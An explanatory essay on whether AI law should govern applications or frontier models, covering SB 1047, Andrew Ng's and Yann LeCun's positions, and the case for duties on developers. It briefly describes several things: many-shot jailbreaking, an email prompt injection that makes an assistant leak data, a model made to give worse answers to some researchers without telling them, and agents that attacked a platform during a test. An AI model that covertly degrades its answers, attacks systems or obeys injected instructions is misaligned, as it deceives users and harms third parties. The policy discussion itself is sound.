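# Regulating AI applications instead of general-purpose models: the argument against frontier AI bills and the replies to it

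## What frontier AI bills ask, and of whom

Laws on artificial intelligence can regulate a product that uses AI, such as a tool that reads X-rays, or the general-purpose model inside the product. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many tasks, and the people who build on or use them choose which. Frontier AI bills are laws or proposals that place duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Many people in research and industry oppose these bills, including the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who founded the online school DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. They argue that the law should govern harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone. Supporters reply that some dangers arise before anyone has built a product, and that nobody can police how a model is used once it is free to download.

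Much of this debate took shape around California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024, which never became law. Its text is unusually explicit about who would have had to do what, and at which stage of a model's lifecycle, so its details are useful background for the arguments.

### From training run to product

The developer of a large language model, a model that reads and writes text, is the company that trains it. The company starts with a network of numbers, called weights, that have random values. In training, the network predicts the next piece of a text, and software adjusts the weights to make the next prediction a little better. After weeks or months of this, the weights are, for practical purposes, the model, and anyone who has a copy can run it and alter it.

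The developer then tests the model, for example to see whether it can write working software or will help with a request for a nerve agent. Often the developer trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Around the same time, the developer's own engineers may start using the model to work on the company's code or on research into the next model. This internal use can begin well before any customer sees the model. Later, the developer releases it, either by keeping the weights and letting customers send requests to its servers, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model.

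A small software firm then uses the model to build a tool that suggests diagnoses from patients' notes. The firm writes instructions for the model, connects it to hospital records and adds a filter for unsafe answers. The model and these additions together form a system. The tool is an application because it puts the model to a particular use, and the firm that offers it is the deployer. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The firm might also fine-tune the model, which means changing its weights by training it further on the firm's own medical data.

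A law aimed at applications applies at this last step. Under United States law, software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease, and the Food and Drug Administration asks for more evidence where the risk to patients is greater. The model's size doesn't matter, so even a small program trained on a laptop can be a medical device. A definition in California's Government Code similarly depends on the decisions a system affects, such as those on housing, credit, employment and health care, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of another AI bill. SB 1047, by contrast, applied before training began, when there was no use to examine yet.

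### How a compute threshold works

A law that applies before training must identify the models it covers by something the developer can know in advance. SB 1047 used the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) in the training run. A FLOP is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. For a language model, engineers commonly estimate the total at six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Two of the six are for making the prediction, and four are for working out how to adjust the weight. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, takes about 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

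The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to a "covered model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The training run in the example would have been over the threshold. With half as much training text, it would have used 6 × 10^25 operations, and the model would not have been covered.

The bill also had rules for operators of large computing clusters, which it defined as able to perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that minimum would take 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical maximum speed. Real clusters fall well short of their maximum. At 40 percent of it, the run would take about 29 days.

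The $100 million condition could exempt a model even if its training run met the threshold of 10^26 operations. A run of that size costs $100 million when cloud computing costs one dollar per 10^18 operations. At two dollars, the run costs $200 million and the bill applies. If the price falls to 50 cents, the same run costs $50 million and is exempt, whatever the resulting model can do. From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, was to update the number of operations every year, but it could not change the $100 million, which was adjusted only for inflation. Falling prices would therefore have narrowed the bill's coverage unless developers moved to larger runs.

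In June 2024, no existing model met SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. The most advanced ones had used roughly a tenth of that, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis of the bill. The committee wanted an adjustable threshold because it did not know whether 10^26 would prove too high or too low. It is a separate question whether the amount of computation used to train a model indicates how dangerous it is.

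The bill also determined who was responsible for fine-tuned copies. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, produced a new covered model and became its developer. Anyone who fine-tuned a model below that level had no obligations under the bill. The committee saw a problem for the original developer, because a stranger could change a model considerably while staying far below the threshold. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures that put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI reported that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or some 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million of that training total.

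The bill's final wording extended many duties to a "covered model derivative", meaning a copy of a covered model, but it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy retrained for $50,000 was neither a covered model nor a derivative of one. The bill still addressed cheap alterations by requiring the original developer to explain how its tests dealt with fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. It is less clear how a court would have treated harm caused by such copies.

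The firm with the diagnostic tool, in any case, had no duties under SB 1047. It had not trained a covered model.

### What a developer had to do

The duties concerned "critical harms", and the list was short:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
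- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it (one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

A biased hiring program or a tool that misses a tumor falls well outside this list. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

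Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers. It had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy it controlled, but not copies that others had downloaded. It also had to adopt a written safety and security protocol that set out the protections, the tests for critical harm, the conditions for a shutdown and the senior staff responsible. The protocol had to be detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety.

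A second set of duties applied before a company released a covered model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation or compliance with the law. The company would have had to meet them, for example, before its engineers used a new covered model to write software. It had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could neither release the model nor use it for those other purposes.

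Each year, the developer then had to review its procedures, send the state's Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by a top executive, and, from January 1, 2026, hire an independent auditor. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the weights or a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm.

Most of this depended on the phrase "reasonable care". In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety plan, whether it had followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. No single factor would have been decisive. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, point out that developers already owe reasonable care under the common law of torts,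 the judge-made law on compensation for injury. On their reading, the bill mostly spelled out the steps needed to meet an existing standard. They seem right about the standard, but the audits, published plans and 72-hour reports were new obligations.

The bill was enforced mainly by the Attorney General, who could sue for damages, court orders and civil penalties. The main penalty applied only to violations from 2026 onward that caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. It could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the $100 million line. A company whose paperwork violations caused no such harm or threat could face a court order but not this penalty. The bill also protected employees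 who reported violations to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. Developers assessed their own models and did not need the state's permission to train or release them.

### The draft Ng attacked and the text that reached the governor

*Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), Ng's best-known criticism of the bill, appeared on June 5 in The Batch (2024), his company's newsletter. It focused on the term "hazardous capability", which is not in the final text. The California Legislature printed an amended draft the same day, so Ng was probably working from the previous draft, but both contained the term. The table compares the June 5 draft with the text the legislature passed in August.

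| | Draft of June 5 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Central concept | "Hazardous capability": the model could help someone cause a listed harm that would be significantly harder to cause without it | "Critical harm" that the model causes or materially enables |
| Standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Exemption | For models that the developer certified as lacking hazardous capability | None |
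| Training | Forbidden while an unreasonable risk remained | Safety measures first, but no such ban |
| Second set of duties | Before commercial, public or widespread use | Before release or any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance |
| Yearly declaration | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause |
| State body | New Frontier Model Division | Existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board |
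| Penalties on developers | No need to show harm or imminent threat | Main penalty only after harm or imminent threat |
| Audits by outsiders | "As appropriate" | Every year from 2026 |

The Assembly committee's June amendments removed the exemption first, and most of the other concessions came on August 15. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, had dropped the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division and changed the legal standard, which some believed weakened the bill. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives the fullest list. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and presents the changes as answers to industry and open-source developers. They include the $10 million floor for fine-tuning and the removal of model shutdown and deletion from the remedies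 the bill expressly named. The bill did become weaker on enforcement, but it was stricter on audits, publication and internal use in August than it had been in early June.

Ng had objected that developers of large models might be liable if someone used a model to do enough damage, a risk no developer could rule out. The final text partly met this objection, because a developer was liable only if it had also failed in a duty, usually the duty of reasonable care. The June draft also imposed duties and stated that "reasonable assurance" did not mean certainty, but giving assurance about what a model cannot do is harder than taking reasonable care. The amendments kept the bill's basic design, however. A developer still had to guard against what other people might do with its model, which was the feature Ng disliked most.

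Wiener had introduced the bill on February 7, 2024 (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024), and the Senate passed it on May 21 by 32 to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on August 28 by roughly three to one, and the Senate agreed to it the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting among other things that it focused only on the largest and most expensive models. He also convened a group of experts on frontier models, and Wiener later introduced another bill, SB 53.

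## The case for regulating applications

Ng made his argument before SB 1047 existed. In December 2023, *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* asked US senators to distinguish between a technology and its applications. The statement was for the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings where the Senate took advice on AI. Ng wanted good rules for applications and called regulation of the technology ill-advised.

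His example of a technology is the alternating-current motor, which people can build into almost anything. A blender or an electric car is an application. Ng thinks regulators can work through the benefits and risks of a blender or a car, but can't regulate motors sensibly without considering what they are for. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, he defines a technology as a tool that people can apply to many problems, and an application as a specific implementation designed for particular customers' needs.

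Ng also told the senators that an AI model is technology, "essentially a piece of math", as long as it stays in a company's data center, where staff test it and no end user can reach it. He said it becomes an application when engineers use it to build software for a particular purpose, such as medical diagnosis.

His other main point is that a company cannot guarantee how others will use its model, because it has no power over what they do with it. He made this argument in Time in August 2024, when SB 1047 was about to reach the governor. Similarly, a motor maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use its motor in a bomb, nor can a pencil maker guarantee that nobody will write something illegal. A law that held the motor maker liable would demand the impossible. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, he predicted that under such a law motor makers would close or sell only motors too small to be useful,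 which would eliminate dialysis machines as well as bombs.

In steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A general-purpose model has a vast number of uses, and far more of them are beneficial than harmful.
2. Whether the model does harm, and how much, depends mostly on the application.
3. Regulators can therefore judge risks and benefits when they look at an application, but not when they look at a model alone.
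4. No developer can guarantee that nobody will misuse its model.
5. A law that makes developers answerable for misuse will lead them to withhold or weaken their models, which costs the public the beneficial uses and hits open-source developers hardest.
6. Laws on applications can deal with the harmful uses.

Conclusion: the law should regulate harmful applications and leave the development and release of general-purpose models alone.

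Ng offers the least support for premise 6, although the conclusion depends on it. If laws on applications can't address some serious misuse, the difficulty of regulating models doesn't show that the public is safe when models are unregulated.

### Three claims that need separating

The argument about motors contains at least three claims, each of which could be true even if the others were false, though people on both sides often treat them as a single claim.

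One argument is that harm depends on how a model is used. Ng credits Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, with the observation that safety is a property of applications, not of models. If this is right, testing a model on its own will reveal little about the harm it will do. But it doesn't settle who should take precautions. Car rental companies, for example, have to check that a driver has a license, even though whether a rented car hurts anyone depends mostly on the driver.

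Another argument is that developers cannot prevent misuse. Ng points out that nobody knows how to stop people from fine-tuning an open model until its trained refusals disappear. For models that stay on a company's servers, he cites many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant giving harmful answers until the model does the same. This is good evidence that no developer can guarantee safety. But a duty of reasonable care requires only that developers make misuse rarer or harder, and this is much weaker evidence that they cannot do that.

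Ng appears to accept that safeguards on a model can work. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards. Ng (2026) wrote in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that the model's limits on hacking and bioweapons seemed well justified on safety grounds, which implies that they have some effect.

The last argument is that duties on models burden open-source developers and protect large companies. Ng wrote in Time that developers found SB 1047 ambiguous, so companies would need lawyers and new bureaucracy to comply. Free projects would suffer most, and fewer people would release open models. Competition would weaken, and academic researchers would lose models they can study for safety problems. All of this could happen even if developers could prevent every misuse.

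Legislators can reduce such burdens by exempting small developers, as SB 1047 did with its $100 million condition. Ng conceded that the dollar thresholds made the bill "less bad". The remaining burden was mostly indirect. A company rich enough to train an open model above the threshold might decide to keep the weights private, and thousands of people with no obligations under the bill would then be unable to build on that model. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because the bill never took effect.

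Ng also questions the motives of those who call for regulation. He told the Senate that large companies stoke fear to get licensing and reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He says non-profits use the same fear to raise money, and individuals use it to earn speaking fees. Some of this is plausible, but several of the largest technology companies opposed SB 1047, which weakens the idea that the bill was their project. A company can also support a good law out of self-interest. Ng has interests of his own as managing general partner of AI Fund and executive chairman of LandingAI, which both have a stake in how much it costs to build with AI.

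### What Ng would regulate

In his Senate statement, Ng also proposes regulations, which are easy to overlook because of his slogans about motors. He wants medical devices and self-driving cars to be safe, lending software to be fair, and social media to be protected from foreign disinformation without loss of free speech. For each application, lawmakers would decide which outcomes they want and write rules to achieve them.

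Ng would make the rules stricter as risk rises, and he judges risk by what an application does and how many people it reaches. An error in a medical device can kill, while an error in a chatbot usually misinforms. He says a company whose chatbot talks to 100 million people creates much greater risk than a research project that tests one on 100 people. He cites workplace safety law as a precedent, since the federal regulator requires more of large employers than of small ones.

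The harm an application can do depends partly on how many people use it. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a million. It would endanger about 100 people if it had 100 million users, but almost certainly nobody if it had 100. Companies with many users also tend to have the money to comply, so Ng expects that a rule whose requirements grow with the number of users would spare start-ups.

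The number of users is a worse guide to risk when one user can do enormous damage. A model that helped a single person make a pathogen would be dangerous even with only 100 users. Ng's tiers would have to catch that case by the nature of the application, and "general chatbot" doesn't sound like a high-risk category. He deals with bioweapons separately. He notes that ChatGPT can advise people on how to win an Olympic medal, but winning one is still very hard. Similarly, an attacker with good advice would still face difficult laboratory work. He wants government agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set out the steps to such an attack, estimate the chance of each, and help write "reasonable regulations to choke off paths to this outcome". He doesn't say whether those regulations could apply to models.

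The program would also require the largest platforms to be transparent. The public learned about many of the problems with social media through whistleblowers, journalists and luck. Ng says that for years YouTube tuned its recommendations to hold users' attention, and that even its employees were not broadly aware that this spread hateful content. He worries that companion chatbots might now be manipulating lonely people without anyone outside the companies finding out. He would extend PATA, a proposed law on researchers' access to social media data, to any company that delivers content to a large audience, so that agencies, academics and journalists could obtain relevant information from it.

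Ng praised two recent examples of the approach in Time. In July 2024 the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible. In August the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, acted against fake product reviews, which AI makes easy to write. Both measures target the people who do the harm and leave the makers of general-purpose models alone. They are reasonable support for premise 6 for harms of this kind, because a victim or an agency can usually act afterwards, and money or a court order can repair some of the damage. They are much weaker support for it when the harm is irreversible.

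### What remains in dispute

A chatbot with 100 million users is an application by Ng's own account, so OpenAI would have duties for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude and Google for Gemini. Some of those duties could apply before launch, since regulators already require evidence that a risky medical device is safe before it goes on sale. Ng and the supporters of frontier AI bills agree that the biggest AI companies should have some legal duties for their most popular products. They disagree about what the law should require before there is a product, or when there never is one.

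In testing before release, a regulator following Ng's approach asks whether a product is safe for its purpose, while a frontier AI bill requires the developer to ask what the model could do in anyone's hands, including a terrorist's. The tests might overlap in practice. It is less clear what Ng's approach would require of a developer that sells other firms access to a model through its servers. Such a service isn't designed to meet a particular customer's need, so by Ng's definition it looks like a technology, although it may have millions of paying users and can do nearly everything the chatbot can.

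Releasing weights is a clearer case, because a developer that publishes weights and offers no product has not made an application. Ng's approach would place the whole legal burden on the people who later use the model, whereas SB 1047 required the developer to assess the model first.

Internal use is harder to classify. Under Ng's statement, a model in the company's data center counts as technology if no end user has access to it. But engineers who use it to write the company's software are using it for a purpose, so one could call that an application whose users all work for the developer. The label would matter little under a rule based on reach, because a few thousand employees are a small audience. SB 1047 explicitly covered internal use.

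### LeCun's version

LeCun already held a shorter version of this view in 2021, when he was Facebook's most senior AI scientist. He told the news agency AFP that he was "generally in favour of regulating a particular application rather than a technology". The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* reports that he was also skeptical of the European Union's newly proposed AI rules, though less harsh than the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who called them a disaster.

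By 2024 LeCun was one of the most prominent critics of SB 1047. His employer, Meta, published the weights of its Llama models, so duties on the release of weights would have affected it directly. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks, endorsed the bill. The Nation (2024) defended it against what the magazine called the critics' "apocalyptic" claims, and quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who predicted that the bill would not stifle progress as they feared. Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither prediction was tested.

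He returned to the subject in June 2026, after the US government had restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. At a trade fair in Paris, he compared the restrictions to a ban on the printing press and said, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no" (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). The comparison fits his view from 2021, because the restrictions applied to the models regardless of how people wanted to use them. It also suits his business, because he had left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which favors open source and had raised €1 billion.

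That autumn he shifted his emphasis to arguing that AI poses little danger. At Sciences Po, a university in Paris, he said on September 16 that large language models are very limited and not a viable path to humanlike intelligence. According to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), his quarrel with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was now about the technology itself as well as its risks. On October 1 he told Forlini (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026) that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and he blamed that year's incidents with AI agents on badly designed containment.

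On October 12 LeCun spoke in Seoul, where he called an AI takeover science fiction. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean news report, quotes him as saying that developers can fine-tune language models to withhold dangerous answers. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. That comparison seems at odds with his opposition to early regulation, since authorities approve an aircraft's design before it carries passengers. He did not say who should set the standards for AI or whether the law should enforce them.

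These later statements support a different argument from the one LeCun made in 2021. His earlier case for regulating applications could hold however much AI advanced, provided that harm still depended on use, but a case based on the limits of current models gets weaker as the models improve. He said in Seoul that today's AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development, and skill with software also makes a model useful to hackers.

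### What Ng kept and changed in 2026

Ng conceded the most on hacking. Through 2026 he continued to distinguish between technology and applications and to oppose liability, but he accepted some measures aimed at frontier models.

In March, Ng (2026) was still asking readers, in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, to support limits on harmful applications, whether or not they use AI. He also backed a White House proposal for a federal law that would override state laws on AI development. States would keep their general consumer protection laws and decide how their own agencies use AI. The proposal would therefore use Ng's distinction to divide power between the states and the federal government. A state could punish fraud committed with AI but could not pass another bill like SB 1047.

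Ng told the Senate in 2023 that AI that finds security flaws in software would favor defenders, who can repair flaws once they find them. He allowed for an exception where the attacker has far better tools, as when a hostile state attacks a regional bank. Anthropic's Mythos later proved much better than earlier models at finding such flaws, and the White House issued an executive order on frontier models. Ng (2026), in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, still expects defenders to win eventually, but he wrote in June that until they catch up there is "a legitimate risk" that calls for proportionate measures.

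He called the order a "close call" and a reasonable compromise. It promotes cyberdefense and sets up a framework for developers to share their frontier models with the government voluntarily. Such a framework concerns what a model can do, whichever product contains it. His support for the order is therefore hard to reconcile with a strict rule that government should deal only with applications, but it is consistent with a looser rule that government should not *force* developers to do things before they have a product.

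In the same letter, he repeats his objection to "unreasonable types of liability on model trainers if others misuse their models". As an example of overregulation, he cites the many US states that require hair braiders to complete hundreds of hours of training for a license. He grants that braiding carries a real risk of lice or infection, but considers it so small that having no rules would be better than having these. He concludes that governments without the technical judgment to strike a balance should generally hold back from regulating.

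Later in June, Ng objected to the export controls on Anthropic's models that LeCun had attacked, which he thought inappropriate. The Commerce Department had required a license for any foreign national to use the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Anthropic responded by switching off Fable 5 for everyone. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, Ng also criticized Anthropic for refusing to let Fable 5 assist researchers who were developing competing language models. At first, the company had made the model's answers worse for these researchers without telling them. Ng saw both company and government control of access as reasons for other countries to invest in open models.

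On September 17, Andrew Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science". Constantin (2026) remarks in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that his wording had barely changed since 2023. In the same interview, Ng acknowledged real risks, including cyberattacks, and called for better testing and safeguards (Asianet Newsable, *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*).

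In New Delhi on October 22, Ng compared AI to a hammer. Nobody blames the hammer when a person dents a wall with it, he said, so "hold the humans that are driving the AI responsible". NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reports that he also warned of businesses that would excuse themselves by saying "my rogue AI did it". His audience would have had OpenAI in mind, whose agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face during a test that July. In such a case the humans driving the AI work for the developer, so Ng's principle would make the developer responsible for harm its model does before release. That puts him closer to his opponents on internal use than his earlier comparison with motors suggests. He has not said whether the developer should also have legal duties before anything goes wrong.

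### Newsom and the investors

Governor Newsom used part of Ng's argument when he vetoed SB 1047. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) faults the bill for ignoring whether an AI system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. Newsom wrote that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. According to Fortune (2024), he asked for a future bill that would cover only AI in such settings. Fei-Fei Li was to lead his new expert group. Li, a prominent AI researcher, had opposed the bill, and her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

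His description of the bill is a little imprecise, since its duties fell on developers and not on the firms that used their models. His alternative also addresses different harms. A test based on critical decisions and sensitive data would cover software that screens tenants or reads medical scans. It might easily miss a general chatbot that explained how to make a nerve agent, because the explanation would involve no patient records and no decision about anyone.

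Newsom also warned that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and that the bill could therefore give the public a false sense of security. Ng likewise rejects size as a measure of danger, but this objection does not support his conclusion that no models should be regulated. If small models can be dangerous in themselves, lawmakers have a reason to choose a better threshold or to regulate more models.

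Investors organized much of the opposition. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator each put together a letter against the bill, and more than a hundred start-ups signed, according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. The magazine also quotes Ng's objection that the bill regulated AI technology instead of applications and so would not have made AI meaningfully safer. Both firms make money when young companies succeed, and many of those companies build on models that someone else trained, so the firms benefit from cheap models and light rules for developers.

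The investors' case can also go well beyond Ng's. An essay by Andreessen Horowitz on its site, a16z, calls the development and spread of AI a moral obligation and "far from a risk that we should fear". If that is right, almost any delay does harm, and there is little need to ask which applications are dangerous. Ng does consider that question, and he wants agencies to have the money and legal powers to answer it.

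In the summer of 2026 many of the same firms signed an open letter in favor of open-weight models. Its case is mostly about competition and customers' freedom to own what they build, so it depends on Ng's claim about costs and hardly at all on his motor analogy. *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, by the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, counts more than 200 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. Ng's theory that large developers want to suppress free competitors would not predict that OpenAI and Google would sign, although signing a letter commits a company to very little.

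Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most of these models run on, publicized the letter and holds a version of the argument himself. According to *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026), Huang told a meeting in Scotland in September that AI is a technology, so lawmakers should regulate the products, and that they can extend existing rules in sectors such as health care and transport. Huang also wants companies to test products strictly in sealed laboratories before release. He seems to regard this as good engineering rather than a legal duty, since he has called safety "an engineering problem, not a legal one".

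A commentary in Fortune (2026) is more moderate. It compares AI with driving and medicine, where people must qualify before they start and then answer for the harm they cause. Tests before release would be the baseline, but most of the oversight would come from independent assessment of how systems behave in the real world. Like Ng, the commentary raises concerns about the effect on start-ups and open-source developers, but it gives outsiders a continuing role, which Huang's version does not.

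### Whether the argument needs a low estimate of risk

Ng also thinks the risk of catastrophe is very low. In an illustrative calculation for the Senate, he multiplied chances of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100 to get a 1 in 10 million chance that AI takes over and causes human extinction within a century. The argument's conclusion may depend on this estimate even though it isn't in any of the six premises, because a law that restricts developers is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs its drawbacks.

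Ng's figure of 1 in 10 million per century implies 800 expected deaths per century among the roughly 8 billion people alive, or 8 a year. A law that halved the risk would save 4 lives a year in expectation, leaving aside future generations. US agencies value a statistical life at somewhat over $10 million, so the law would be worth perhaps $50 million a year, or less if it slowed useful products. If the chance of extinction is instead 1 in 1,000 per century, the same law would save 40,000 lives a year in expectation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. People whose estimates differ this much will disagree about the law whatever they think of the motor analogy.

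The sum leaves out smaller catastrophes, including the cyberattacks and bioweapons that SB 1047 was mainly meant to address, and Ng gave no comparable number for those. If developers could do nothing about misuse, duties on them would be pointless at any level of risk, and Ng would not need a low estimate. But he accepts that some safeguards are justified, and LeCun accepts that developers can train models to withhold dangerous answers. If duties might reduce the danger, an argument against having any must show either that the danger is small or that the duties are very burdensome. Ng's conclusion about the hair braiders, for example, is persuasive because the worst that can happen is an infected scalp.

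A more modest position does not depend on an estimate of the odds of catastrophe. It holds that regulation should start with applications, and that anyone who proposes a duty on developers should show what it would prevent and what burden it would impose. Ben Lorica, who writes the technology newsletter Gradient Flow, takes roughly this view. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, November 2026), he says that he considers the odds of an AI catastrophe fairly low and prefers to govern applications through existing laws in each sector. He also supports several of the proposals he reviews for regulating frontier developers.

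He would require developers to secure their training environments, watch for unauthorized activity by AI agents and report serious incidents with internal models. He thinks the incidents of 2026 showed that developers were not containing their own systems well enough. He also favors giving independent evaluators real access to developers and their models, including models the public never sees, because he doesn't think companies should be the ones to evaluate their own work.

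He is doubtful about other proposals. He asks how a law could ban AI systems from improving themselves when nobody has an enforceable definition of self-improvement, and whether an engineer using a coding agent to improve a training program would count. He is also unsure about liability, because when an application causes harm, a court would have to separate a fault in the underlying model from a mistake by the company that deployed it. Ng seldom discusses this problem.

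## The case for duties on model developers

In July 2023, before Ng's statement to the Senate, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made the first full argument for regulating the most capable models themselves. Its 24 authors worked at universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim. The company affiliations fit Ng's suspicion that large developers want regulation to keep rivals out, although the paper also warns that regulation can strengthen companies that are already dominant.

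"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defines frontier AI models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale, such as the ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon. The word "could" matters because many of the precautions the paper proposes come before anyone knows whether a model has such an ability. In the paper's view, no model available in mid-2023 had one.

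Anderljung and colleagues leave out specialized models, even dangerous ones. Researchers once set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues would leave such systems to targeted laws, because anyone who builds a system for that purpose intends the harm or at least foresees it. Their position on narrow tools is therefore close to Ng's. But they think general-purpose models are different, because rules for particular sectors would miss some of the worst dangers.

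### Three problems with general-purpose models

The first problem is that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. As developers add data and computing power, a model's average error in predicting text falls fairly smoothly, but its skill at a particular task can jump. Anderljung and colleagues cite modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as examples. Other researchers dispute whether the jumps are real.

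Both sides could be partly right. Suppose a task has 20 steps and fails if any one goes wrong. If the model's chance of getting each step right rises from 80 to 95 percent, its chance of finishing the task rises from about 1 percent (0.8^20) to about 36 percent (0.95^20). A developer who only checked whether the model could finish the task would be surprised by the jump, but could have seen steady progress by measuring single steps.

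Capabilities can also grow after release. Users discovered that models solve more problems when asked to reason step by step. Access to a calculator or a search engine makes a model more capable without any change to its weights. Sector regulators supervise hospitals, banks and power plants, but none supervises criminals, who would benefit most from a model's unnoticed ability to plan attacks. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want thorough testing before release.

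This evidence also counts against relying on such tests, because if users keep finding new abilities for years, the developer's tests will miss some. The paper quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that a company has to give a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. Anderljung and colleagues accept this and propose that developers keep monitoring a model after release and repeat the risk assessment when something new turns up. That can work while the model stays on the developer's servers, but if the weights are public, the developer can't recall the model even if it learns of the danger.

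Second, nobody knows how to make a deployed model reliably safe. Users find wordings that get around a model's trained refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in material that a model reads. For example, a harmless-looking email might contain text that makes the recipient's AI assistant send private data to a stranger.

Ng infers from the same weakness that a developer should not have to answer for other people's misuse. Anderljung and colleagues infer that the developer should find out what a model can do before releasing it to the public, and in some cases should not release it at all. They disagree about who should bear a risk that nobody can remove, so the facts about jailbreaks don't settle which of them is right.

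The paper also concedes much of Ng's claim that harm depends on use. It states that harmfulness "may depend almost entirely on context that is not visible during model development". For example, a company and a propagandist might ask for the same persuasive text, and a model that refused the propagandist would also refuse the company. It adds that nearly all attempts to stop bad uses also hinder good ones. This is a reason for a frontier AI bill to cover only a short list of harms, as SB 1047 did. Safeguards in a model make more sense against requests that are dangerous from almost anyone than against requests that are harmful only if the user means harm.

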